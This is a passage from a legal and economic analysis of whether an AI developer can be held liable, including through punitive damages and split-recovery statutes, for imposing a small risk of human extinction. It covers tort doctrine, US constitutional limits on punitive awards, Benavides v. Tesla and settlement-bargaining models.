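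The best-known opponent is the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who argues in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that science alone can't determine what risk one person imposed on another, because that depends on what the person imposing it ought to have known. Weil's formula also depends on what the developer ought to have known, since it uses the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated. But that makes the $10 a strange measure of harm. If the developer should have run one more test, and the test would have raised the estimate to one in 100,000, the plaintiff's harm would rise to $100 even though nothing in her life had changed.

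Finkelstein could avoid this by treating probability as a frequency, so that a 10% risk means that 10% of people in similar situations get hurt. That works reasonably well for car accidents, but human extinction has no past cases to count. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, objects to using frequencies even where there are plenty of data. He argues that regulators have no good moral reason to care about risk in this sense, and that imposing it shouldn't be a tort if torts require harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that neither an estimate nor a frequency can interfere with the victim's interests in the way a harm must, because an estimate is a fact about what someone believes or ought to believe, and a frequency is mostly a fact about other people.

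### Risks that take away options

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) gives a different explanation of why risks matter. He compares a risk to a hidden trap. Even if nobody steps in it, the trap takes away the option of walking safely across that ground. With enough traps, a person could hardly go anywhere. Oberdiek thinks people have an interest in a good range of options, and that putting them at risk can set back this interest without physically hurting or frightening them.

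The comparison with a trap does not fit the plaintiff's case. A trap makes one path worse than the others, but the danger of extinction was the same whether she went to work, stayed in bed or moved abroad. Oberdiek could say that it made all her plans slightly more likely to fail. Anthony Sebok, reviewing the article for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, imagines someone secretly aiming a revolver, with one of its six chambers loaded, at a person eating dinner. The gunman pulls the trigger, but the gun does not fire. Sebok asks in what sense the diner's autonomy changed, since her options are now what they were before. Once the developer has shut the system down, the plaintiff's options are also the same as before.

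Oberdiek accepts that some risks don't reduce a person's options in any way that matters. A trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city. Bowen objects that babies and people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease can't make the kind of choices Oberdiek has in mind, yet playing Russian roulette with a baby is obviously wrong. On Oberdiek's account, the developer might have wronged only the plaintiff by exposing her and her newborn daughter to the same risk of death.

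### Wrongs that do no harm

The developer may still have wronged the plaintiff. A drunk driver who swerves past a pedestrian owes her an apology, even if she was looking the other way. Oberdiek thinks the driver has wronged her. Rowe and Bowen deny that the risk is a harm, but they allow that imposing it could still wrong her. A person can have a right not to be shot at, and someone who shoots at her and misses has violated it.

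One can therefore hold that the developer wronged all 8 billion people but harmed only the patients. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Ronen Perry, 2023) challenges the rule that a negligence claim requires harm. According to Jotwell's review, Adar and Perry consider negligence a wrong to the person put at risk, whatever happens afterwards, and would require harm for compensation but not for the right to sue.

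This may be the most attractive position for the plaintiff because it takes her complaint about the danger seriously, but it doesn't bring her much money. A court could declare that the developer had violated her rights, or award her a token sum, but the extinction risk would have caused her no loss to compensate.

### Negligence in the air

American courts have dealt with a version of this question for a century. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railroad platform in New York when two guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit her.

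New York's highest court dismissed her case. As Cardozo (1928) explained in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, the guards might have been careless with the package, but nothing about it suggested danger to someone standing so far away. She had to show "a wrong personal to her", not just "negligence in the air", and couldn't sue as "the vicarious beneficiary of a breach of duty to another".

The AI plaintiff has a stronger claim than Palsgraf did, because anyone who can foresee human extinction can foresee danger to her. The developer therefore owed her, like everyone else, a duty to take care not to cause extinction. But under Cardozo's rule she can sue only for breach of the duty owed to her, and nearly all of the $800 million reflects duties owed to others.

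Judge Andrews, who dissented in Palsgraf, wrote that someone who drives recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch, and that this is "a wrong to the public at large". That phrase seems to support Weil, but Andrews used the idea to decide who could sue, not how much each person could collect. He would have let Palsgraf recover for her own injuries although nobody could have foreseen them. He also said that damages require an injury caused by the negligence, so the driver of the car he missed would get nothing.

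### Paying for tests and lost chances

People who have breathed or swallowed something dangerous sometimes sue the company responsible before they get ill, asking it to pay for regular checkups, which lawyers call medical monitoring. Geistfeld (2024) says the hard question is whether someone with no bodily injury should recover the cost of the checkups, which is a financial loss. In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky say these plaintiffs are best understood as asking a court to order the company to fund the checkups, not as seeking damages for a completed tort.

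States disagree about such claims. Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023) reports that New Hampshire's highest court refused to treat an increased risk as an injury, even for people who had to pay for tests, and lists seven other states with the same rule. In a Colorado case about factory emissions, described by the law firm Dechert (2025), an appeals court held that an increased risk of illness doesn't by itself give standing to sue. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Georgia's highest court required plaintiffs to first allege an injury the law recognizes, but didn't decide whether those who do can get medical monitoring.

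Suppose a patient who took the trial drug needs a $2,000 liver test every year for twenty years. A court that allowed her claim might order the developer to pay $40,000. That is much more than $10, but it would pay for tests she needs because of the drug. A plaintiff suing over an AI system that nearly killed everyone would have no comparable test to pay for.

The plaintiff could also claim for fear. Goldberg and Zipursky think that if such claims are allowed at all, the plaintiff must have faced an objective threat, which makes the claims similar to assault (in law, making someone fear an immediate attack). A plaintiff who spent months terrified that the system would kill her family might have a claim on this basis. One who learned of the danger after it had passed would have a weaker claim. In either case, the damages would be for her own distress.

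The doctrine closest to Weil's arithmetic is loss of a chance, which mostly concerns medical mistakes. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, an English case from the 1980s, a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury from a fall. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent disability, and awarded him a quarter of the damages for it. The House of Lords reversed the award because the fall would probably have disabled him anyway. But Sebok notes a slow but steady increase in the number of jurisdictions that allow some claim of this kind.

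The trial judge multiplied a probability by a loss, as Weil does, but the boy had ended up disabled. If he had recovered fully despite the delay, there would have been no disability to multiply by one quarter. The plaintiff in the worked case is like a boy who recovered, because she survived the risk of extinction. A court could extend the doctrine to chances that made no difference in the end, and it would then award her one millionth of the value of her life, or $10.

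### Eight billion claims for $10

If everyone alive has a $10 claim, the claims total Weil's $80 billion. The developer could therefore owe the whole sum in damages, but only $10 to each person.

With ordinary risks, courts don't need to award damages to everyone exposed, because waiting to see who gets hurt works well enough. Suppose a product gave each of 8 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 8,000 of them would die. At $10 million per death, the company would owe $80 billion, and nobody would have to pay the survivors for having been at risk.

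Waiting to compensate victims until after the harm doesn't work for extinction, because either nobody dies or everyone does, leaving no bereaved families to sue the developer. This is the strongest reason to make the developer pay for the risk itself. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends the philosopher David McCarthy's idea that people should be liable for the risks they impose. One of its examples involves an incurable cancer, where compensation after the harm is inadequate, and extinction is an extreme case of the same problem.

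Even so, a theory of this kind makes the developer liable to each person for that person's risk, so the plaintiff would recover $10 and her neighbor would recover $10. But if Perry is right that the risk harmed nobody, there are no losses to add up, and the $80 billion can only be justified as a deterrent.

Winning the argument about harm doesn't help the plaintiff much. If she persuades a court that a risk of extinction is a compensable harm, she has also shown that the other 8 billion people have their own claims to the damages. If she loses the argument, she can't claim any of the damages as compensation.

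### Does her injury entitle her to the other shares?

She does differ from nearly everyone else in one way, because the system made her ill. Where judges refuse to hear cases from people who have only been at risk, she can still bring one, and she might be able to include her own $10 in it when nobody else could.

Being able to sue doesn't entitle a plaintiff to damages for other people's losses. Suppose a phone company overcharges 8 million customers by $10 each and mistakenly cuts off one of their lines, which costs that customer's business $1 million. She is the only one with enough at stake to hire a lawyer. She should get her $1 million and her $10, and perhaps something for exposing the overcharging, but the disconnection gives her no claim to the rest of the $80 million in overcharges.

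Her lawyer might answer that the overcharging and the disconnection were separate mistakes, whereas the same fault in the AI system both injured the patient and endangered everyone. That distinction is fair. But as with the elasticity term in Weil's formula, a close link between her injury and the danger doesn't make the danger to other people a wrong against her.

It also doesn't help the plaintiff that she and the others all had their lives at stake. In *Palsgraf*, the guards had threatened a passenger's package, while Palsgraf was suing over her bodily safety. Cardozo thought this mismatch made her case look especially weak, but he added that the result would have been the same if the interests had matched.

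People can sometimes acquire other people's claims. Andrews mentioned the insurer that pays for a fire and then sues the person who negligently started it. If the plaintiff had paid everyone on earth $10, she would have a good argument for collecting $80 billion from the developer. Otherwise the others would have to transfer their claims to her, or a court would have to let her represent them in a class action, where she would collect the money on their behalf.

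## Whether the US Constitution allows awards that count risks to others

An American court that wanted to award the plaintiff $800 million would have to consider the developer's rights as well as hers. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking anyone's property, including the developer's money, without due process of law. (In the disputes over split-recovery statutes, the complaints came from plaintiffs.) A report by the Congressional Research Service (2007) explains that, under the US Supreme Court's reading, due process limits the size of punitive damages as well as the procedure for setting them. States have broad discretion, but they can't impose "grossly excessive" punishments.

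### Counting harm that didn't happen

In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Court let a plaintiff keep punitive damages of more than 500 times its loss. TXO, an oil and gas company, wanted to pay Alliance lower royalties for drilling on land in West Virginia. It bought a worthless claim to the land and sued to cast doubt on Alliance's rights. Alliance spent $19,000 on lawyers and won, and a jury added $10 million in punitive damages.

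Justice Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices who agreed on the reasons but not a majority. He compared the $10 million award with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance put that loss at several million dollars in royalties, and Stevens thought the award was acceptable even if the true figure was only $1 million. He also borrowed an example from a West Virginia court, in which a jury could reasonably make a man pay thousands of dollars for firing a gun into a crowd even though, by luck, he broke only a $10 pair of glasses.

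The gunman in the TXO opinion, who fires into a crowd but breaks only a pair of glasses, is an example of a near miss that fits Weil's argument very well. Justice Stevens also mentioned the possible harm to other victims if similar behavior were not deterred. But TXO had set out to cheat Alliance in particular, and the millions of dollars at stake were Alliance's own.

### The three guideposts

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court struck down Dr. Gore's $2 million award over his repainted car, which was 500 times his $4,000 loss. It gave lower courts three guideposts for deciding whether an award is excessive:

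1. How reprehensible the defendant's conduct was.
2. How the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff.
3. How the award compares with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

Gore's award did badly on all three guideposts. BMW had cost him money without endangering anyone, and Alabama's maximum fine for this kind of deception was $2,000. Stevens, this time writing for the majority, wrote that neither Gore nor "any other BMW purchaser" had faced any additional potential harm. That remark left open whether a later plaintiff could count a danger to other people.

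*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages matter much more. The Court struck down a $145 million punitive award to the Campbells, whose compensatory damages were $1 million. Justice Kennedy wrote that few awards with a ratio above single digits would satisfy due process. He added that the limit might be a punitive award equal to the compensatory damages when those are substantial, as he considered the Campbells' to be. Utah's supreme court then cut their punitive damages to about $9 million.

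Kennedy also rejected the Utah court's argument that the award was justified partly because State Farm would be punished in only one out of every 50,000 cases. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, such a low chance of punishment would justify an enormous multiplier, but Kennedy thought that chance had no bearing on whether the award was proportionate to the harm.

The Court allowed for ratios above the single-digit limit where outrageous conduct causes only a small economic loss, and Posner upheld punitive damages of 37 times the bedbug victims' compensation. This exception is unlikely to help a plaintiff who already has $1 million in compensatory damages.

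### Jesse Williams and the other smokers

Jesse Williams smoked three packs of Marlboros a day for most of his life and died of lung cancer, according to Justia's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). His widow sued the manufacturer for tricking him into believing that smoking was safe. Her lawyer asked the Oregon jury to consider how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in the state over the past 40 years. He told them that cigarettes would kill ten of every hundred smokers and that Marlboro had a third of the market. The jury awarded about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

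The lawyer used a rough version of Weil's arithmetic, multiplying a number of people by their chance of dying. Philip Morris had asked the judge to tell the jurors not to punish it for harming people who could bring their own lawsuits, but the judge refused.

By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a state can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring nonparties, whom Justice Breyer called "strangers to the litigation". This is close to the line Colby had drawn between private and public wrongs. Breyer worried that the defendant couldn't properly answer the charge. Some of the other smokers might have known that cigarettes were dangerous, but Philip Morris couldn't prove it when none of them was in court. The jury would also have to guess how many victims there were and how badly each was hurt.

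Breyer still let juries hear about the other smokers. Conduct that endangers many people is usually more reprehensible than conduct that endangers a few, so a jury may consider harm to nonparties in judging how bad the defendant's conduct was, but it may not punish the defendant for that harm itself. He added that a lawyer could argue that conduct posed "a grave risk to the public" even if it hurt only the plaintiff.

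The patients' lawyers could therefore tell the jury that the developer had released a system that might have killed everyone, and ask for a larger award because of it. But they couldn't ask the jury to work out what 8 billion deaths would cost and charge the developer for a share.

### Can a jury follow this distinction?

Oregon's supreme court had already said that it didn't see how a jury could consider harm to others without punishing the defendant for it. Stevens, now dissenting, agreed, writing, "This nuance eludes me." If jurors add $10 million because injuries to others made the defendant's conduct worse, they are punishing the defendant for those injuries. Stevens argued that a murderer whose bomb also injures dozens of bystanders deserves a harsher sentence than one who hurts only his intended victim.

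Justice Ginsburg's dissent was about the jury instruction that Philip Morris had requested. The instruction would have let jurors consider harm to others when deciding what punishment was reasonable in relation to Williams's injury, but forbidden them to punish the company for that harm. She couldn't see how a juror was supposed to apply both parts. Justice Thomas joined her dissent and repeated his view that the Constitution doesn't limit the size of punitive damages.

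The dissenters are more persuasive when a jury announces a single number without explaining its reasoning. Breyer answered that state courts must protect defendants when the evidence or the lawyers' arguments create a significant risk of confusion. But a judge who gives the right instruction still can't check whether the jury followed it.

Weil's formula makes the rule much easier to enforce because it includes N, the expected harm to everyone. A judge reviewing an $800 million award would see N in the calculation. A jury that acted only on its outrage at the developer might therefore have a larger award upheld than one that carefully followed Weil's instructions.

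Philip Morris's victory didn't save it any money. Oregon's supreme court upheld the $79.5 million award again in 2008, holding that the jury instruction the company wanted was wrong under state law for other reasons. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case again, then dismissed it without deciding whether an award 97 times the compensation was excessive.

### Whose potential harm counts

The widow could point to *TXO*, where Stevens had considered harm that never happened. Breyer replied that the Court had always meant "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". He quoted Kennedy's reference in *State Farm* to harm or potential harm "to the plaintiff" and italicized those last three words. Stevens had also mentioned other BMW buyers in *Gore*. The Court settled the question of harm to others in *Philip Morris*, where Breyer said that *Gore* had left it open.

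Weil might use one gap in the rule. It forbids punishing a defendant for injuring nonparties, and the developer didn't injure the 8 billion people. Breyer's worries about fairness also apply less to extinction than to smoking. The developer wouldn't need to question each person about what he knew, since practically none of them had agreed to the risk. The number of people is known, and all of them would have suffered the same fate. The developer could call its own experts to dispute the probability of extinction.

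The jury would still have to guess at the probability. It would also be strange if Oregon could punish a developer for risks to other people when it couldn't punish Philip Morris for killing other smokers. A court would probably apply Breyer's definition of potential harm and refuse to count those risks.

The plaintiff's own life was in danger too, so under that definition she can count the potential harm to herself. How much it helps depends on whether the court discounts for probability:

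| Harm that the court compares with $800 million | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Her injury | $1 million | 800 to 1 |
| Her injury and the expected loss from the risk to her life | $1,000,010 | Almost 800 to 1 |
| The full value of her life | $10 million | 80 to 1 |
| The expected harm to everyone | $80 billion | 1 to 100 |

The award looks modest only in the last row, which *Philip Morris* rules out. She could cite *TXO* to justify using the full value of her life, since Stevens considered what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had succeeded, without discounting for the chance of failure. A nine-to-one ratio would then support $90 million. But a company that tries to steal royalties has a real prospect of getting them. Ignoring the probability of harm makes much less sense when that probability is one in a million, because a developer that had an even chance of killing her would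 face the same limit.

An award capped at nine times her actual loss could not exceed $9 million. She might not get that much, because Kennedy called the same sum as her $1 million loss substantial. In her favor, the system made her ill, whereas State Farm had caused the Campbells financial and emotional harm, and the Court treats physical injury and indifference to safety as signs of reprehensible conduct. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a nine-to-one ratio in a racial harassment case against Tesla. The judge offered the plaintiff, Diaz, $13.5 million in punitive damages on $1.5 million in compensation, as the most that the evidence and the Constitution would support. Diaz chose a new trial instead.

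If the ordinary harm were $100 million and all the injured people won nine times their losses, the developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages, about 1% of the $80 billion. The same cap would apply if the system had been a thousand times as dangerous. At that level of harm, Weil's formula stays within nine to one only if the chance of extinction is below about one in 89 million. Above that, the developer would pay nothing extra for making the system more dangerous.

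### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest recent dispute over these limits in a case about automation arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

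In August 2025, a federal jury put the total loss at $129 million and found Tesla 33% to blame, so the company owed $42.57 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests the jurors agreed that Tesla should have designed Autopilot to work only on the roads it was built for and to do more to keep drivers attentive.

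Justifying punitive damages against Tesla didn't require imagining a larger disaster, so the case doesn't test an award scaled to a catastrophe. Much of the argument has been about which loss to compare with the $200 million in punitive damages. The ratio is 4.7 to 1 against Tesla's share of the compensation and less than 1.6 to 1 against the full $129 million. The choice also affects Florida's cap of three times compensatory damages, which is $127.7 million based on Tesla's share and $387 million based on the full amount. The two sides had agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensation, according to Michigan Public (2025), but afterwards they disagreed about whose compensation they had meant.

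Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the punitive damages or cut them to $42.57 million. It relied on *Philip Morris* to argue that she could consider only McGee's car, not the others Tesla had sold with the same system. For the third guidepost, Tesla therefore compared the $200 million award with the $21,000 penalty that federal law allows for one unsafe vehicle, a ratio of more than 9,500 to 1. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, which supports Tesla on appeal, mentions the same $21,000 but also a maximum of $105 million for a related series of violations, and the jury's award was less than twice that maximum.

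Bloom upheld the whole judgment in February 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports her view that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, she compared the punitive damages with the full $129 million.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of all three states want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues for a one-to-one limit. It cites *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), in which the Supreme Court called one to one a "fair upper limit" and cut the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* spill to about $500 million. The Court was applying maritime law, not the Constitution,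 but the foundation points out that the justices drew the ratio from ordinary cases around the country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

If the judges accept a one-to-one limit for substantial injuries, the plaintiff in the worked case could expect at most about $1 million in punitive damages from a federal court in those three states. Even if they rule for the crash victims, the victims' ratio of 4.7 to 1 would give her only $4.7 million.

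### Would a public fund solve the problem?

Sending the excess to a public fund avoids giving the plaintiff an undeserved windfall, but it doesn't answer the developer's objection to paying the excess at all. Under *Philip Morris*, where the money goes makes little difference to that objection. Oregon's split-recovery statute gave the state 60% of punitive damages at the time, and the majority applied its new rule without accounting for the state's share. Only Stevens thought that share relevant, as further support for treating the award like a criminal sanction, which a court can increase because of harm to bystanders.

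A fund could also make the award subject to the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *Browning-Ferris Industries v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), a Vermont waste company had won about $51,000 in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages from a competitor. The Supreme Court held that the ban doesn't apply when the government neither brought the lawsuit nor has a right to any of the money. It didn't decide whether the ban applies when the government takes a share. Justice O'Connor would have applied the ban to punitive damages regardless of who collects them, and Justice Stevens endorsed her position in his *Philip Morris* dissent. Ford raised the Eighth Amendment issue over Georgia's 75% share before settling.

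The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines might allow an award scaled to a catastrophe more readily than due process does. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the Court wouldn't let the government keep it all. The Court asked whether the fine was grossly out of proportion to the gravity of the offense, which is a different test from comparing it with one victim's loss. Endangering 8 billion people is about as grave as an offense can be. The developer would answer that the Court also considered the harm the offense caused and the penalties the legislature had set for it.

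Even after a favorable ruling on fines, the due process rules would still apply, because a private plaintiff would still be asking a jury to punish the developer for risks it imposed on nonparties. The government would be in a different position if it sued for its own civil penalty, because it would be a party representing the public and wouldn't need to present the danger to everyone as part of one patient's case.

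### What a statute could change

The legislation that Weil prefers to a court ruling would answer some of these objections. The Court limits punitive damages partly because defendants need fair notice of how severe the penalty could be. If a legislature published the formula before the first injury, developers could not claim to be surprised that they had to pay for catastrophic risk. They still would not know the amount, because that would depend on which experts the jury believed.

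A legislature could also set a civil penalty for reckless deployment, which courts could compare with the award under the third guidepost. A large award would look much less arbitrary beside a penalty of up to $1 billion than beside the $2,500 that California seeks for each of OpenAI's violations. But a state cannot authorize juries to punish defendants for harm to nonparties, because the Supreme Court has held that this violates due process.

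Weil might say that he is setting a price, not punishing anyone. This fits his economic reasoning, but it creates a legal problem if courts still award the money as punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation argues, citing *State Farm*, that due process allows punitive damages only for conduct reprehensible enough to deserve more than compensation. A developer that had tested its system conscientiously could use that argument against any punitive award, whatever its ratio to compensatory damages.

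A legislature would be constitutionally safer if it set the charge itself instead of relying on punitive damages. Arkansas once limited train fares and let any passenger who paid too much collect a penalty of $50 to $300 from the railroad. Two sisters who were each overcharged 66 cents won $75 apiece, about 114 times their loss. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the penalties, reasoning that a legislature may fit the amount "to the public wrong rather than the private injury", even when the passenger keeps the money.

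Judges still use this more lenient test for damages set by statute. In 2012, a federal appeals court applied it in approving $222,000 in copyright damages against a woman who had shared 24 songs online. So the Constitution probably doesn't forbid a windfall as such. A legislature could try to openly award the injured patient damages for a danger to everyone, or it could send the money to a public fund.

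To fit the precedent, the statute would need to state the amounts rather than leave the court to estimate the cost of extinction. It might set damages at $80 million for a one-in-a-billion risk and $80 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, with a few steps in between. A court could still strike down a penalty that was wildly out of proportion to the offense. The precedent involved a 66-cent overcharge, and no court has relied on it to approve anything near $80 billion. The developer would have a reasonable case against the penalty if the evidence for the level of risk assigned to it was poor.

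Counting risks to people outside the state raises a further difficulty. In *Gore*, the Court wouldn't let Alabama punish BMW for sales that were lawful in other states, partly because one state shouldn't set policy for the rest. A developer could argue that California has no authority to charge it for risks to people in Ohio or India. If a court counted only the risk to Californians, the $80 billion would fall to $390 million, and the plaintiff's 1% share would be $3.9 million. Congress could prevent disputes over which state may collect for whom by setting one national charge.

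## How splitting awards affects lawsuits, settlements and verdicts

If a public fund takes 75% of the charge for catastrophic risk, but only after a judgment, the developer and the plaintiff have a reason to settle first. How much the fund loses depends on how they bargain.

### The bargaining range

Suppose the plaintiff in the worked case has an even chance of winning $801 million and a trial would cost each side $20 million. If she could keep everything she won, her expected net gain from a trial would be $380.5 million and the developer's expected cost would be $420.5 million, so both would prefer to settle for any amount in between. If she could keep only 25% of the punitive damages, a win would bring her $201 million and her expected net gain would fall to $80.5 million, while the developer's expected cost would stay the same.

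| Rule | Least she would accept | Most the developer would pay | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the whole award | $380.5 million | $420.5 million | $400.5 million |
| She keeps 25% of punitive damages | $80.5 million | $420.5 million | $250.5 million |

A settlement at the new midpoint would give the plaintiff $250.5 million, which is less than she would get without the split but more than the $201 million she would keep if she won in court. The developer would pay $150 million less than at the old midpoint, and the fund would get nothing.

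### Daughety and Reinganum's model

The midpoint is only a guess about where two people might settle. Daughety and Reinganum's *Found Money?* (2000) works out what the two sides would do if both bargained rationally. In its model, the defendant knows how likely a court is to find him grossly negligent, and therefore liable for punitive damages, but the plaintiff doesn't. This suits an AI case, since the developer has seen its own test results. One side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the other refuses, they go to trial.

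To keep the formulas short, assume that the developer will certainly owe compensation, C. Write P for the punitive damages, q for the chance that the court awards them, f for the fraction the plaintiff keeps and c for the developer's trial costs. If the plaintiff knew q, she would accept any offer of at least:

C + q × f × P

(Her lawyer's percentage doesn't affect this choice, because he takes the same cut of a settlement as of her share of a verdict.) A trial would cost the developer, on average:

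C + q × P + c

The difference is q × (1 − f) × P + c, which grows with the state's share. The two sides can split this amount between themselves by settling without giving the state a share.

They don't always settle, because the plaintiff can't see q. If she accepted every low offer, a developer with a terrible case would make a low offer too. She therefore has to reject low offers often enough to make bluffing unprofitable. When the developer makes the offer, the chance of a trial is:

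1 − [(q(1 − f)P + c) / ((1 − f)P + c)]^(f / (1 − f))

For a developer with q = 0.5 in the worked case, this is about 20% if the plaintiff keeps a quarter of the punitive damages, and it approaches 100% as her share approaches the whole. Reducing her share leads to fewer trials because it lowers all the settlement offers, so the developer saves less by bluffing, while a trial still costs it the full award.

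Suppose that, as far as the plaintiff knows, every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the developer's trial costs are $20 million, the model gives these averages for the worked case:

| Who makes the offer | Plaintiff keeps | Chance of trial | Developer's total cost | Fund receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100% | 97.5% | $421 million | Nothing |
| Developer | 25% | 23% | $147 million | $41 million |
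| Plaintiff | 100% | 97.5% | $421 million | Nothing |
| Plaintiff | 25% | 56% | $343 million | $93 million |

The 97.5% figure isn't realistic because it assumes that the plaintiff knows nothing about q, even though hundreds of millions of dollars depend on it. But the split reduces both the number of trials and the developer's costs, whichever side makes the offer. The fund would average $300 million if every case went to trial, but it loses most of that money because cases settle.

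If a state took all the punitive damages and the developer made the settlement offer, every case would settle for compensation alone, and the punitive damages would deter nobody. Daughety and Reinganum calculated that a state seeking the most revenue should usually take about half. Iowa could take 63–70%, because it pays the lawyers from the state's portion, which makes a trial more attractive to plaintiffs.

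They also found that splitting awards can encourage weak lawsuits, because a client who would keep less after a trial settles more readily, which saves her lawyer the cost of trying the case. The effect appears only when the punitive damages are small compared with trial costs or the defendant is unlikely to be liable. In AI cases, it would mostly help lawsuits that are unlikely to succeed.

Kahan and Tuckman (1995), in *Special Levies on Punitive Damages*, were less certain about settlements. In their model, the parties choose how much to spend on a lawsuit, and a levy reduces both the plaintiff's spending at trial and the award the defendant can expect to pay. The levy could either encourage or discourage settlement. They also found that some kinds of levy may have no effect when plaintiffs' interests conflict with their lawyers'.

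In a state that pays the lawyer before dividing the award, a lawyer with a one-third fee receives $267 million of an $800 million award, whatever the state takes from his client. He therefore has as much reason to want a trial as he would without the split. Daughety and Reinganum assume that the client alone decides whether to settle. But a sick patient with no legal training may well follow her lawyer's advice, in which case the split would cause fewer settlements than their model predicts.

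### Experiments with students

*Split-Award Tort Reform and Settlement Outcomes* (Nikitin, Babcock and Landeo, 2004) tested similar predictions on 70 undergraduates at the University of Alberta. A student playing a company first chose how much to spend on preventing accidents, then bargained with a student playing the plaintiff. The researchers compared a game in which the plaintiff kept the whole punitive award with one in which the state took half.

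Significantly more pairs settled when awards were split. The companies' litigation expenses and the plaintiffs' net compensation were both significantly lower. The researchers' model predicts that a company in this position will spend less on safety, and have more accidents, because accidents cost it less. An AI developer in the same position might test its systems less.

Landeo (2009), in *Tort Reform, Disputes and Belief Formation*, ran a more realistic experiment with 106 participants and let plaintiffs in the split group keep only 25% of the award. Each pair read a fourteen-page file about a lawsuit for $1 million in punitive damages. They then had up to four rounds to settle by exchanging messages on a computer. Each failed round cost both of them $10,000 in the game's currency.

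| Result | Plaintiff kept 100% | Plaintiff kept 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Average settlement | $442,000 | $210,000 |
| Pairs that settled | 59% | 75% |
| Company's average total loss | $519,000 | $362,000 |
| Plaintiff's average net compensation | $464,000 | $179,000 |

The companies lost 30% less under the split, although a verdict would have cost them the same either way. With only 53 pairs, the difference in how many settled could easily be due to chance, but the differences in the amounts were statistically significant.

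Plaintiffs in the split group held out for more than the theory predicts. Before bargaining, they said they would accept no less than $328,000 on average, though the most they could keep from a court award was $250,000, a quarter of the $1 million they were suing for. They may have been thinking about what they deserved as well as what they could win. Asked what a fair settlement would be, they said $402,000 on average, compared with $605,000 among plaintiffs who could keep everything. The split had lowered the amount they considered fair, but that amount was still higher than what they could get in court.

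A real plaintiff might hold out in the same way and get more from the developer than the model predicts. But these participants had no lawyers and were competing for payments of up to C$35, and it is hard to know how they would have behaved with $200 million at stake.

### What happens in real cases

Nobody has comparable numbers for real lawsuits. Landeo (*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, 2014) explains that researchers may see how a case ends but usually can't see the negotiations, so they can rarely tell what caused a settlement. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Utah, for example, enacted its split-award statute while a very large lawsuit was pending, and the case then settled. Daughety and Reinganum think this fits their theory, though the case might have settled anyway.

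*Patton v. Target*, an Oregon case, shows the incentive more clearly. A federal jury awarded $900,000 in punitive damages, of which the state could have claimed 60%. Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Supreme Court decides certified question from Ninth Circuit* (2010) reports that the parties settled for an undisclosed amount after the verdict but before the judge entered judgment. The settlement gave the state nothing. Oregon objected that it already had a right to its share, but the state supreme court held that the parties could settle without the state's consent. According to the notes to the Oregon Revised Statutes, the court confirmed a year later that the state can enforce its share as a creditor only after judgment is entered.

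Under that rule, an AI developer could wait for the verdict, learn that it owed $800 million, and still settle with the plaintiff before the fund acquired any rights.

Iowa monitors these cases more closely. Daughety and Reinganum note that staff from the state attorney general's office enter them to protect the state's interest, and advise the parties in negotiations after a trial. In 1992 an Iowa jury awarded $300,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages to two hotel guests who had discovered a two-way mirror in their room, with a crawl space behind it. After the trial, they settled for $1 million, of which $700,000 counted as punitive damages. The state still received only about $292,000, compared with the $1.67 million or so it would have collected if the verdict had stood.

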